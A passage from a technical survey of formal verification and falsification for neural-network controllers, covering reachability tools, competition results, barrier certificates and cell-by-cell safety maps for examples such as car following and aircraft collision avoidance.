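Some excess remains wherever the network bends or the plant's motion is curved. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones. If its input can lie anywhere in a range of width *w* centred on zero, a straight line that stays above the bend has to rise *w*/4 above it. If the range lies entirely on one side of zero, it contains no bend and there is no error. Replacing a curved term in the plant's equations, such as *x*², with a straight line across a range of width *w* causes an error of up to *w*²/4. Halving the cell therefore reduces the curvature error to a quarter and removes the ReLU error in pieces where the neuron no longer switches. The remaining errors widen the starting set for the next control period, which makes the next errors larger.

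Tighter sets take longer to compute. Tran and colleagues checked one property of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, without a plant. Using zonotopes, a simpler kind of set, they proved the property for two networks in a total of 3 seconds. With approximate star sets, they proved it for 29 in 52 seconds. Exact star sets, which follow every neuron's switch separately, took 23 minutes but determined whether the property held for each of the 45 networks.

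### How current tools combine search and proof

Several verifiers for neural controllers include a search for failures, so an engineer can run a small version of the pipeline in a single tool.

CORA follows the order of the pipeline most closely. It simulates random runs, confirms a violation if it finds one, and otherwise attempts the proof. It represents sets as polynomial zonotopes, whose curved boundaries suit the output of a network.

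CROWN-Reach has a sampling-based falsifier and a separate procedure that splits the initial set and analyses the pieces in parallel. It combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant to preserve the link between state and control. Sasaki and colleagues do not describe rechecking the falsifier's failing runs with error bounds.

JuliaReach's developers choose the starting point for each validated simulation by hand instead of searching for one. The choice requires some insight into the problem, although a corner of the initial set was enough for the double pendulum and the airplane.

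NNV, the tool of Tran and colleagues, reverses the order by computing reachable sets first. If they stay clear of the unsafe set, it returns "safe". If an over-approximation touches the unsafe set, NNV calls its falsifier, which simulated 1,000 random starts in their car-following test. NNV returns "unsafe" if one of these runs fails and "unknown" otherwise. For linear plants with ReLU controllers, NNV can also compute the reachable sets exactly. It then returns the complete set of failing starts and needs no falsifier.

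That car-following test shows a disadvantage of proving first. The lead car braked harder than in the competition version, and Tran and colleagues used two models of the plant, a linear one in discrete time and a nonlinear one in continuous time with a small friction term. With the lead car starting at 29 to 30 m/s, NNV proved the linear version safe in under ten seconds but took almost six minutes to find the nonlinear version unsafe. For a nonlinear plant, NNV computes only over-approximations, and in that case it returns "unsafe" only when a random run fails. Doing the random runs first would probably have avoided most of the wait.

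The two verdicts also show that a proof for one model can mean little for another. Tran and colleagues were surprised that the nonlinear version failed at every starting speed they tried. They had trained the network on the linear model, and they suggest that the friction term caused the failures.

None of these four tools uses S-TaLiRo or Breach. CORA, CROWN-Reach and NNV rely on plain sampling, which works well when failures are common. If one start in a thousand fails, 1,000 random runs have a 37% chance of missing every failure. If one in ten thousand fails, the chance is 90%. Guided search can do much better when failures are this rare, as the gearbox and magnet benchmarks showed, so an engineer with a difficult controller has good reason to run a separate falsifier before the verifier.

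### What the tools settled in 2025 and 2026

The 2026 competition for neural controllers had 12 benchmarks, some with several controllers or starting conditions. All four tools ran on the same server. The table gives each verdict with the time in seconds, and a dash means the tool reported no result.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.1 | proved, 0.5 |
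| Unicycle | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 | – | proved, 7.1 |
| Cart with rotating weight, stay in box | proved, 9.0 | proved, 2.9 | – | proved, 65.6 |
| Same cart, reach target (tanh output) | proved, 2.4 | proved, 5.9 | proved, 0.04 | proved, 0.1 |
| Same cart, reach target (sigmoid) | proved, 4.7 | proved, 7.1 | proved, 0.04 | proved, 0.1 |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.6 | violated, 0.03 | proved, 4.1 |
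| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown, 5.6 | proved, 67 | – | proved, 825 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | violated, 5.6 | violated, 1.2 | – | violated, 0.4 |
| Airplane | violated, 6.8 | violated, 6.1 | – | violated, 1.9 |
| Rotating rigid body | proved, 5.2 | proved, 3.2 | contradictory, 0.9 | proved, 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | – | unknown, 9.5 |
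| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 | – | – | unknown, 7.5 |
| Navigation, standard controller | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | – | unknown |
| Navigation, robust controller | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22 | proved, 33 | proved, 7.6 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | proved for a smaller set, 227 | unknown, 6.5 | – | – |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (8 variants) | 3 proved, 5 violated, under 0.3 each | 3 proved, 5 violated, under 0.4 each | – | 2 proved, 2 violated, under 0.1 each |

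The three tools other than immrax settled 21 of the 23 variants, proving 14 and finding violations in seven, and their results never conflicted. This count excludes immrax because it models the controller as acting continuously.

Every violation took less than seven seconds to find, while the slowest proof took almost an hour. This difference favours searching first, but the violations in this set were all easy to find with a few random runs or a guess at a corner. The times are therefore a poor guide to how long a search would take when failures are rare.

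The aircraft problem has eight variants because its original requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, which some tools can't handle efficiently. The organisers therefore allow two simplified strategies, in which the pilot either always picks the middle acceleration or picks whichever brings the aircraft closer together. With an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the problem safe under the first strategy and found a violation under the second. An engineer who saw only the first result could easily mistake it for a proof of the original requirement.

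The pole on a cart is one of the two remaining open problems. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds over a 10-second horizon, for a total of 500 control periods, ten times as many as in the car-following problem. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this high frequency causes the excess. CORA's proof covers a set 40% as wide as the original in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of its volume.

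The other open problem is spacecraft docking. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to its requirement, a speed limit that varies nonlinearly with distance. That can't be the whole explanation, because CORA's reachable set explodes over time, and that set doesn't depend on the requirement. The competition report gives no results from a guided falsifier for either open problem, so either could still have a failure that random sampling missed.

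The navigation problem shows how much the difficulty of a proof depends on the controller. A robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, and the organisers provide two networks of the same size. One comes from standard reinforcement learning. The other, the robust network, comes from training that updated the weights using whole sets of states instead of single points. CROWN-Reach needed 640 boxes to prove the standard network safe and 25 for the robust one. CORA took 412 seconds for the standard network and 2.3 seconds for the robust one. An engineer who plans to attempt a proof can therefore save a lot of work by choosing a suitable training method.

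Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, give the previous year's results for the same benchmarks on the same hardware. None of the four tools has gained or lost a verdict since then. The main change is in JuliaReach's speed, after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries. Its double-pendulum proof now takes 14 minutes instead of 40, and its slowest proof for the cart with the rotating weight takes 66 seconds instead of 232. The robust navigation proof slowed from 5.2 seconds to 7.6.

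NNV also took part in 2025 and settled 15 of the 23 variants. It returned "unknown" for the rest because its over-approximations were too loose. For the single pendulum, it needed 1,400 boxes and 99 seconds, while JuliaReach needed 12 boxes and 11 seconds. NNV showed that the airplane violates its requirement by computing reachable sets from a smaller starting region, without using random runs.

NNV did not return in 2026, but Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) present a new version in *NNV3*, with a probabilistic mode for problems where sound analysis is intractable. This mode uses conformal inference, a statistical method that derives its guarantees from samples. A cell that passes only in this mode has statistical support but no proof, so it stays "unknown" on the pipeline's map.

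### Simulations that suggest a barrier certificate

In the handover described so far, passing runs help only with planning, and the verifier starts its proof from nothing. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, use passing runs to construct the proof itself. Their proof takes the form of a *barrier certificate*, a function B that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

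- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- wherever B(x) = 0, the motion of the closed loop makes B fall, which in symbols is ∇B(x) · f(x) < 0

A trajectory starts where B is zero or negative. To reach an unsafe state, it would have to cross to where B is positive, which the third condition rules out. The argument doesn't require computing reachable sets and has no time horizon, so it proves safety for all time.

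Such a function is hard to find. Tuncali and colleagues look for a function W that is positive and falls along every trajectory, and then set B = W − ℓ for a suitable number ℓ. They choose the form of W in advance, for example a quadratic, but not its coefficients. The procedure has five steps.

1. Simulate the loop from random starting states. At each simulated state, "W is positive here" and "W falls here" are linear inequalities in the unknown coefficients.
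2. Solve these inequalities with linear programming to get a candidate for W.
3. Ask an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas has a solution, for any state outside the initial set at which W does not fall.
4. If the solver returns such a state, simulate from it, add the new inequalities, and go back to step 2.
5. If it proves that there is none, choose ℓ so that the region where W ≤ ℓ contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones. Check both conditions with the solver.

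A small invented example shows how a failed check improves the candidate. An object has position *p* and velocity *v*, and under its controller *p*′ = *v* and *v*′ = −*p* − *v*. Both values start between −0.5 and 0.5, and any position with |*p*| ≥ 2 is unsafe. W has the form *ap*² + *bpv* + *cv*².

Suppose the first simulations contain only states with nonzero velocity, and linear programming proposes W = p² + v². Its rate of change, −2v², is negative at all those states. The solver then finds the state *p* = 1, *v* = 0, where the rate is zero. If *b* is the coefficient of pv in W, the rate at this state is −*b*, so the new inequality requires *b* to be positive. The next candidate could be W = 1.5p² + pv + v², whose rate of change is −p² − v². This is negative everywhere except at the origin, which lies inside the initial set. W is at most 0.875 on the initial set and at least 5 on the unsafe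 set, so ℓ = 3 completes the certificate.

The state that the solver returned shows only that the candidate was wrong; the system in the example is safe. The procedure can also stop without determining whether a system is safe, either because no coefficients satisfy all the inequalities or because it reaches its limit on attempts. In that case, another form of W might still work.

Simulation errors can't make the proof wrong, because the simulations only supply candidates and the solver checks them independently. Tuncali and colleagues simulate in MATLAB, check with the solver dReal, and assume that the deployed controller matches dReal's version. MATLAB and dReal may treat exponential functions and network weights slightly differently.

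Their test case is a car that has to follow a straight path at constant speed. The state has only two variables, the distance from the path and the error in heading. A network with one hidden layer sets the steering, and the researchers proved that the car never leaves a safe region around the path. The method handled networks with a thousand neurons, as many as the largest controllers in the 2026 competition, and it isn't limited to ReLU. However, the plant is far simpler than a quadrotor, and the researchers note that they have not tried the method on real designs. Their model also assumes that the network acts continuously, so the certificate doesn't automatically cover a controller that reads its inputs at intervals.

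### When searching first saves time

A search costs time on every cell, including those where it finds nothing. Let *s* be the time to search a cell, *p* the time for a proof attempt, and *q* the probability that the search finds a counterexample. A pipeline that goes straight to the proof spends *p* on each cell. If it searches first, it always spends *s*, and it spends *p* only on the cells that the search doesn't break. The average cost is then

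s + (1 − q)p

Searching first takes less time on average than the proof alone exactly when *s* < *qp*, where *s* is the search time, *p* is the proof time and *q* is the chance that the search finds a counterexample. With a 2-second search, a 60-second proof attempt and a 10% chance of finding a counterexample, searching first takes an average of 2 + 0.9 × 60 = 56 seconds per cell, compared with 60 for the proof alone. With the same search and proof times, the two approaches take equal time when *q* is 1 in 30.

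The comparison is slightly different for NNV's order, because NNV also searches when the proof is inconclusive. If a proof attempt succeeds with probability *a*, proving first takes *p* + (1 − *a*)*s* on average, and searching first is faster when *as* < *qp*. With *a* = 0.8 and the other numbers unchanged, NNV's order takes 60.4 seconds per cell.

The 2026 times show that whether a search before the proof is worthwhile depends heavily on the problem. CROWN-Reach's quadrotor proof took 3,466 seconds, so a 2-second search of the initial set would be worthwhile even with only a 1 in 1,700 chance of finding a failure. JuliaReach proved each of its two safe aircraft variants in about 0.02 seconds or less, so a 2-second search beforehand could never save time.

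The calculation assumes that a proof attempt on a broken cell takes the full time *p* and yields nothing useful. A verifier that stops as soon as its enclosure touches the unsafe set may spend less time on broken cells. If it averages 15 seconds on those cells, going straight to the proof takes 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 15 = 55.5 seconds per cell, slightly less than searching first. However, stopping early still doesn't produce a counterexample. A proof attempt on a broken cell can also yield useful results, such as NNV's complete set of failing starts for a linear plant or a proof that the cell is wholly unsafe.

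A counterexample also makes only the proof attempt on the whole cell unnecessary. If the engineer wants to know which other starting states in the cell are safe, the pipeline has to divide the cell and attempt proofs on the pieces, some of which will need their own search for counterexamples.

The probability *q* also falls during a run, because early searches tend to find the common failures and leave cells where failures are rarer. A pipeline can estimate *q* from the share of recent searches that found a counterexample, and go straight to the proof once this share drops below *s*/*p*. This rule accounts only for time, so an engineer who needs a concrete failure to repair the controller may want to keep searching anyway.

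## Building the map of safe, unsafe and unknown cells

The falsifier and the verifier each return a verdict on one cell at a time. To combine these verdicts into a map of the initial set, the pipeline needs rules for what to do after each one and when to stop.

### The algorithm

The pipeline keeps a queue of cells that still need work. The queue starts with either one cell covering the whole initial set or several large cells that together cover it.

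```
put the first cells in the queue
while the queue is not empty and time remains:
    take a cell C from the queue
    if C contains no stored counterexample:
        search C, and store any failure that validated
        simulation confirms
    if C contains a stored counterexample:
        if a verifier proves that every start in C fails:
            label C "wholly unsafe"
        else if C is larger than the minimum size:
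            split C and put the pieces in the queue
        else:
            label C "falsified"
    else:
        if a sound verifier proves C safe:
            label C "proved safe"
        else if C is larger than the minimum size:
            split C and put the pieces in the queue
        else:
            label C "unknown"
for every cell left in the queue:
    label it "falsified" if it contains a stored
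    counterexample, and "unknown" otherwise
for every label:
    report the volume of its cells as a share of the initial set
```

The minimum cell size guarantees that splitting ends. Each search and each proof attempt needs its own time limit, since one difficult cell could otherwise use up all the available time. An engineer who doesn't need detail inside the failing regions can label a cell "falsified" as soon as it contains a confirmed counterexample, and spend the remaining time on undecided cells.

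The reported shares measure volume. They are probabilities only if all starting states are equally likely.

### Sixteen cells for a braking car

In an invented example, a car brakes at 5 m/s² towards an obstacle *d* metres ahead. From speed *v* it needs v²/10 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle when v²/10 exceeds *d*. The initial set covers speeds from 0 to 20 m/s and distances from 0 to 40 metres. Dividing each range into four gives 16 cells, each with 6.25% of the volume. Each cell is half-open, including its lower edges but not its upper ones, so every start belongs to exactly one cell.

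The formula gives the true status of each cell. A cell is safe if even its fastest car can stop within its shortest distance, which holds for seven cells. It is wholly unsafe if even its slowest car cannot stop within its longest distance, which holds for three. The other six are mixed.

Suppose a verifier overstates the stopping distance by up to 20%. For top speeds of 5, 10, 15 and 20 m/s, its bounds are 3, 12, 27 and 48 metres. It proves that six of the seven safe cells are safe. It fails on the cell with speeds from 5 to 10 m/s and distances from 10 to 20 metres, because its bound there is 12 metres and the shortest distance in the cell is 10.

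Suppose also that the search finds a failure in all six mixed cells, and that the formula itself serves as the proof for the three wholly unsafe ones. The map then looks like this:

| Distance (m) | 0–5 m/s | 5–10 m/s | 10–15 m/s | 15–20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40 | proved safe | proved safe | proved safe | falsified |
| 20–30 | proved safe | proved safe | falsified | falsified |
| 10–20 | proved safe | **unknown** | falsified | wholly unsafe |
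| 0–10 | falsified | falsified | wholly unsafe | wholly unsafe |

The hardest failure to find is in the cell from 10 to 15 m/s and 20 to 30 metres. Only about 2% of the starting states in this cell lead to a crash, so uniform sampling needs 47 simulations on average to find one. If the search missed every crash, the verifier still could not prove the cell safe, because its bound of 27 metres exceeds the cell's shortest distance of 20 metres. The cell would therefore be marked "unknown".

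The car stops in time from two thirds of the initial set, but the proved cells cover only 37.5% of it. Most of the safe starts outside the proved cells are in the falsified cells, where 61% of the starts are safe.

Cutting the unknown cell into quarters, at 7.5 m/s and 15 metres, settles three of its four parts. The part from 7.5 to 10 m/s and 10 to 15 metres stays unknown. Further splitting settles more of it, but never all of it if the verifier's bound on stopping distance stays 20% too high on small cells. A car at 9.9 m/s needs 9.8 metres to stop, but the verifier's bound is 11.8 metres, so it can never prove that a start at that speed 10 metres away is safe. Starts like this make up 1.7% of the original cell. Real verifiers usually become more precise as cells shrink, so splitting can settle more of the cell.

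Quartering all 16 cells changes the shares as follows, if the search again finds a failure in every mixed cell:

| Label | 16 cells | 64 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Proved safe | 37.5% | 48.4% |
| Wholly unsafe | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| Falsified | 37.5% | 21.9% |
| Unknown | 6.3% | 4.7% |

### Where to split, and what splitting costs

Mixed cells lie along the boundary between safe and unsafe starts. The braking example has 6 mixed cells out of 16, 14 out of 64, and 28 out of 256. Each halving of the cells' side lengths roughly doubles the number of mixed cells and roughly halves their share of the volume.

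Refining the map takes many more cells in higher dimensions. With *n* dimensions, halving every side multiplies the total number of cells by 2ⁿ and the number on the boundary by about 2ⁿ⁻¹. In six dimensions, halving the mixed volume therefore takes about 32 times as many boundary cells. On the quadrotor benchmark, JuliaReach could verify only a set a hundred times narrower than the full initial set in each of six dimensions. Covering the full set with boxes of that size would take a trillion of them.

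Splitting along every dimension also wastes work on variables that don't matter. If the braking example included the temperature in the car, each split would produce eight pieces instead of four, in pairs that differ only in temperature. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) halved their cells along three dimensions at once. As future work, they suggest identifying the variable that most influences the system and splitting only along that one.

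One simple measure of a variable's influence is the rate at which the safety margin changes with it, multiplied by the cell's width in that variable. For the braking car, the margin is *d* − v²/10. At the centre of the unknown cell, each extra 1 m/s reduces the margin by about 1.5 metres, so the cell's 5 m/s range of speed changes the margin by 7.5 metres. Its 10-metre range of distance changes the margin by 10 metres, so distance should be split first. In the cell from 15 to 20 m/s and 30 to 40 metres, speed changes the margin by 17.5 metres and should be split first. The measure ignores the verifier's excess, so it can miss a variable that has little effect on the real outcome but still loosens the bounds.

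Cells can vary in size. In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) studied a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough momentum to climb out. They wanted to prove that the car always reaches the top. If the over-approximation allows the car to remain in the same cell after one step, the car could appear to stay there forever, so they split every such cell. This produced 341,523 cells, with the smallest at low speeds, at the bottom of the valley, and on a slope where the engine barely overcomes gravity.

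The proof succeeded for every starting state. With random disturbances to the engine's force, it succeeded up to a disturbance level of 0.25, but the car still reached the top in worst-case simulations at levels below 0.5. Between those two levels, the method found neither a proof nor a failure.

The way a robot senses its surroundings can determine how they are divided into cells. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) look for safe starting positions for a robot that measures distances with lasers. They divide its surroundings into cells so that every laser reading is a linear formula of the robot's position within each cell. They then mark the cells that touch an obstacle, work backwards to find every cell that could lead to one of these, and treat the rest as safe. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number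 of lasers and obstacle corners, so they first use a coarser division based on a few of the lasers.

### Labelling a whole region from one simulation

Another way to save work is to get more out of each simulation. Donzé, Krogh and Rajhans (2009), in *Parameter Synthesis for Hybrid Systems with an Application to Simulink Models*, divide a set of parameters, which can include the starting state, into safe, unsafe and uncertain parts. They simulate the centre *p* of each box and compute a *sensitivity matrix* S(t) alongside the trajectory x(t). The matrix records how much each state variable at time *t* changes when each parameter changes slightly. For any other point *p*′ in the box, the estimated state is

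x(t) + S(t)(p′ − p)

Applying this formula to the whole box gives an estimate of the reachable set. The algorithm compares the estimate with the unsafe set, as a verifier would, to label the box safe or unsafe. If neither label fits, it halves the box in every dimension and tries again, until all the uncertain boxes are smaller than a chosen size.

The estimate is exact when the motion follows linear equations, but otherwise it can be too small. For example, suppose a box covers braking cars with speeds from 5 to 10 m/s and distances from 9.5 to 10 metres to an obstacle. At the centre speed of 7.5 m/s, the stopping distance is 5.625 metres and grows at a rate of 1.5 metres for each extra 1 m/s. Extending that rate to 10 m/s predicts a stopping distance of 9.375 metres, so the box looks safe. But a car at 9.9 m/s needs 9.8 metres to stop, so it hits an obstacle 9.5 metres away.

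Donzé and colleagues include a check for such errors. For each smaller box, they compare the estimate from its own centre with the one from the centre of the larger box, and call the smaller box uncertain if the two differ too much. In the braking example, the difference for speeds from 7.5 to 10 m/s is 0.78 metres, well above the actual error of 0.16 metres. The check is cautious in this case, but it compares two estimates with each other, not with the true value. If a neural controller released the brakes only in a narrow band of speeds between the two centres, neither simulation would reveal it.

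The paper states that its reachable sets are "not guaranteed to be conservative". It proves that the error shrinks at least as fast as the square of the box's size, but the algorithm has no value for the constant in that bound. The test case is a quadrotor with a conventional controller, so the paper has no evidence on neural controllers. A box that this method labels safe would still be "unknown" on the pipeline's map, but the method could show, with little computation, where a sound verifier is likely to succeed.

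In 2019, Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani, in *Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers*, obtained exact labels for a narrower class of systems. Their plant moves in discrete steps and is *piecewise affine*, meaning that a linear formula plus a constant gives the next state, with different formulas in different regions. ReLU networks have the same structure, and so does the closed loop. The requirement is to reach a goal region without leaving the permitted states. The algorithm repeats four steps:

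1. Pick a random state without a label, and simulate until the run reaches the goal, leaves the permitted states, or enters a region that already has a label.
2. Record which formula applies at each step. For a ReLU network, this depends on which neurons are active.
3. Solve a linear program to enlarge the starting state into a flat-sided region whose states all follow the same sequence of formulas and end in the same place.
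4. Give that region, and the regions it passes through, the label "safe" or "unsafe".

The algorithm needs no grid, and within the model there is no excess to cause false alarms. The researchers also prove that, under mild assumptions, the probability of labelling any given state that succeeds or fails in finite time approaches one as the algorithm continues, but they give no convergence rate.

One example is an inverted pendulum that can bounce off a wall. For one neural controller, the map contained a thin unsafe strip inside a large safe region, so a tiny change in the starting state could turn success into failure. A uniform grid could easily have missed the strip's shape. The map for another controller had an unlabeled area, where the pendulum kept bouncing off the wall without reaching the goal or leaving the permitted states. Those runs would have been counterexamples if there had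 been a deadline for reaching the goal.

Each region must stay within a single formula at every step, so large networks, which have many formulas, lead to very small regions. The neural controllers in the example had only a few neurons per layer, and an earlier network was too large for the method. Decision trees that imitated that larger network were easier to handle because they have only one formula per leaf.

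### Two maps of aircraft collision avoidance

Clavière and colleagues produced a map for a much larger controller, the neural version of ACAS Xu, which computes how an unmanned aircraft should turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. The controller uses five networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Every second, one of them selects whether the aircraft flies straight or turns left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The intruder flies straight at the same altitude. An encounter begins when the intruder comes within 8,000 feet, and a collision occurs if it comes within 500 feet.

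The starting positions form a circle around the aircraft. A single box around that circle would also contain its centre, where the two aircraft have already collided, so a proof has to use smaller cells. The researchers divided the circle into 629 arcs and the intruder's heading into 316 ranges, which gives 198,764 cells. When the proof failed for a cell, they cut that cell into eight pieces, then cut each failed piece into eight again.

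Over-approximation also adds possible commands. If each box could lead to all five commands every second, a single cell could produce up to 95 trillion boxes in 20 seconds. The program therefore merges nearby boxes that share a command whenever it has more than five boxes. Merging keeps the computation manageable but makes the result less precise.

After about 12 days on a machine with 24 processor cores, the program had proved 90.3% of the initial set safe. This is only approximately the share of starting states, because the figure weights boxes equally and a box around an arc also contains points off the arc. Coverage was around 75% where the intruder approached from the front left or front right, and those two directions also took about 50 times as long as the others. Coverage elsewhere was between 85% and 100%.

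Clavière and colleagues did not search the other 9.7% for failures, but they propose adding a falsifier to do so. Searching before the proof might have saved more time. This splitting scheme can make up to 73 proof attempts per cell (1 + 8 + 64), and all 73 fail if every start in the cell leads to a collision.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) divides the whole state space into cells, not just the initial set. A network verifier first determines which advisories the controller can give anywhere in each cell. For each possible advisory, the algorithm bounds where the aircraft can be one second later and marks every cell that overlaps this region. Starting from the cells in which an encounter can begin, it repeats this until it marks a collision cell or the set of reachable cells stops changing. If the set stops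 changing first, the system is safe for all time.

They tested two simplified systems of their own, one that advises pilots to climb or descend and one that advises turns.

| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Questions to the network verifier | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Processor time for those questions | 5.5 hours | 227 hours |
| Time until the reachable set stopped changing | 29 seconds | 115 seconds |

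The last row counts from when the aircraft are no longer separated in the other direction, so only the controller's manoeuvre keeps them apart. Both systems were safe for all time if the aircraft accelerated or turned as the model assumes. VerticalCAS remained safe when the acceleration differed from the assumed value by up to 5 ft/s². With a difference of 6 ft/s², the algorithm reached a collision cell, possibly only because of excess.

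Clavière and colleagues object that this method checks only whole seconds, so it could miss a collision in between. They are right in general, but the objection doesn't undermine the main HorizontalCAS result, where the proved separation was 1,046 feet. The two aircraft fly at 200 and 185 feet per second, so they can approach each other by at most 385 feet between checks, which leaves at least 661 feet. The VerticalCAS result at 5 ft/s² is more vulnerable, because the proved separation was 101 feet and the limit is 100.

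### What a label covers

A label on the pipeline's map applies only to trajectories that *start* in the cell, only up to the horizon, and only in the model that the verifier used.

A trajectory from a safe cell can pass through cells with other labels. On the map above, a car that starts at 14 m/s, 30 metres from the obstacle, is in a cell that the verifier proved safe. By 24.8 metres it has slowed to 12 m/s and is in a falsified cell, and by 18.5 metres it has slowed to 9 m/s and is in the unknown cell. It then stops 10.4 metres from the obstacle. The falsified cell contains other states from which a car would crash, but this car never passes through them.

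With a short horizon, a trajectory from a safe cell can even end in a wholly unsafe one. Suppose the requirement is only that the car doesn't crash within one second. No car moving below 20 m/s travels more than 17.5 metres in that time, so the cell from 15 to 20 m/s and 20 to 30 metres is safe. A car that starts there at 19 m/s and 20 metres is moving at 14 m/s after one second, with 3.5 metres left. It is then in the cell from 12.5 to 15 m/s and 0 to 5 metres, where every car crashes within the next second.

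A safe label therefore covers only the time up to the horizon. An engineer can extend it to all time by proving that every trajectory from the safe cells is in a safe cell when the horizon ends, since the same argument then applies to each later horizon. Julian and Kochenderfer's proofs for all time use this kind of repetition.

The starting state also includes the controller's memory. ACAS Xu chooses its network according to the previous advisory, which the map by Clavière and colleagues assumes was "clear of conflict". The map therefore doesn't show whether an aircraft that is already turning is safe, even if its position matches a proved cell.

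The model matters just as much. Julian and Kochenderfer's first VerticalCAS proof assumed that pilots react immediately. With a delay of up to three seconds, the reachable set included collisions, because the network could keep reversing its advice while the pilot was still following the previous advisory. Adding a rule against a second reversal restored the proof, but only for the controller with that rule.

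### Restricting starts and retraining

The most direct use of the map is to permit only starts in cells proved safe. For the braking car, this would allow 37.5% of the initial set on the coarse map and 48.4% on the finer one, so refining the map makes the same controller usable in more situations. An engineer who stops refining early also has to exclude safe starts whose status is still unknown.

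Julian and Kochenderfer tested restrictions of this kind on HorizontalCAS by excluding intruders that first appear inside a circle around and ahead of the aircraft. The algorithm still reached a collision when the circle's radius was 6,000 feet, but it proved the system safe when the radius was 6,800 feet and the centre was slightly further ahead.

Measurement errors complicate such rules. If a speedometer reads 4.9 m/s with an error of up to 0.2 m/s, the car could be in the cell below 5 m/s or the one above, so both cells need to be safe. The controller may also react to the inaccurate measurement. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed for position errors of up to 5%, the network analysis took about a hundred times as long. The proof also failed, because the network might keep switching between strong left and strong right turns.

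A monitor could switch to a more robust controller for the other starts instead of forbidding them, as Clavière and colleagues suggest. This helps only if that controller has its own proof for those starts. Sadraddini and colleagues propose training a second controller to steer the system from the first controller's unsafe region into its safe region, where the first controller can take over.

The map can also guide retraining, since it shows where the controller fails or where a proof is difficult. Julian and Kochenderfer improved HorizontalCAS by lowering the penalty for issuing alerts and retraining the networks. The new version issued alerts more often, but it remained provably safe when turn rates differed from the assumed values by up to 0.2 degrees per second. The proof for the old version had failed under a slight deviation.

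Retraining changes the network's weights, so proofs for the old network no longer apply. Stored counterexamples are still useful, because rerunning a few thousand starting states takes little time. If a starting state still fails, its cell remains falsified once validated simulation confirms the new run. If it passes, the cell becomes unknown, since other starting states in it may fail. The pipeline can keep the old division into cells as a first guess, but it has to repeat the proofs, which for HorizontalCAS takes another 14.8 billion queries to the network verifier.

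Smaller changes may leave some labels intact. The following table applies to requirements of the form "never enter the unsafe set":

| Change | Proved safe | Falsified | Wholly unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network or plant model | prove again | rerun the counterexample | prove again |
| Longer horizon | prove again | keep | keep |
| Shorter horizon | keep | check the time of the violation | check the times of all violations |
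| Larger unsafe set | prove again | keep | keep |
| Cell split into pieces | keep for every piece | keep only for the piece with the counterexample | keep for every piece |

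## What the unfalsified remainder proves

If a search finds no crash in an unknown cell, that alone proves nothing about the starting states it did not simulate. Even after a million passing runs from the cell, the next run could crash, however close its starting state is to the others.

An engineer who wants to conclude more from passing runs has to add an assumption. With a proven limit on how fast robustness can change, passing runs can become a proof. Random sampling and statistical models can give only probabilities, which are valid under conditions that a guided search usually violates.

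### A proven limit on how fast robustness changes

Robustness ρ has a *Lipschitz bound* L if it never changes by more than L times the distance between two starting states:

|ρ(x) − ρ(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖

If a run from *x* has positive robustness *r*, every starting point less than *r*/L from *x* also satisfies the requirement. One simulation therefore proves a ball of starting points safe, and if such balls cover a cell, the whole cell is safe. The earlier argument used the same kind of bound to show that every speed from 15.5 to 16 m/s leads to a crash.

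The number of simulations needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Suppose the initial set is a cube with sides of length 1, L is 4, and every run has a robustness of 0.2. Each run then clears all starts within 0.05 of its own. If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, the cleared region is a box with sides of 0.1, and covering the cube takes 10ᵈ simulations in *d* dimensions. That is 100 simulations in two dimensions and a million in six, the number of dimensions that vary in the quadrotor benchmark. With straight-line distance, the boxes must be smaller, and six dimensions take about 240 million simulations.

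The cleared regions also shrink where the margin is small. In the unknown cell of the braking map, speeds range from 5 to 10 m/s and distances from 10 to 20 metres. The margin changes by at most 2 metres for each m/s of speed and by 1 metre for each metre of distance. A car that starts at the centre of the cell stops with 9.4 metres to spare, but under this bound the margin could fall by up to 10 metres between the centre and the worst corner, so one run from the centre does not clear the cell. Four runs, one from the centre of each quarter, clear three of the quarters. The last quarter contains starts with margins arbitrarily close to zero, so no finite number of runs clears all of it.

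A proven bound for the whole closed loop can also be very large. If two nearby states separate at a rate of at most K times their distance, that distance can grow by a factor of up to e^(KT) in T seconds. With K = 1 and the 5-second horizon of the car-following problem, the factor is about 148. When a controller chooses from a list of commands, there may be no finite bound, because two almost identical starts can lead to different commands.

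An estimate of L from the steepest change between neighbouring samples proves nothing, because it can be far below the true value. Suppose the samples are 0.1 apart and all have a robustness of 0.2. The estimate is then zero, which would certify the entire initial set. But if robustness falls to −0.1 in a band 0.02 wide between two samples, the true L is at least 30.

### What independent random runs can show

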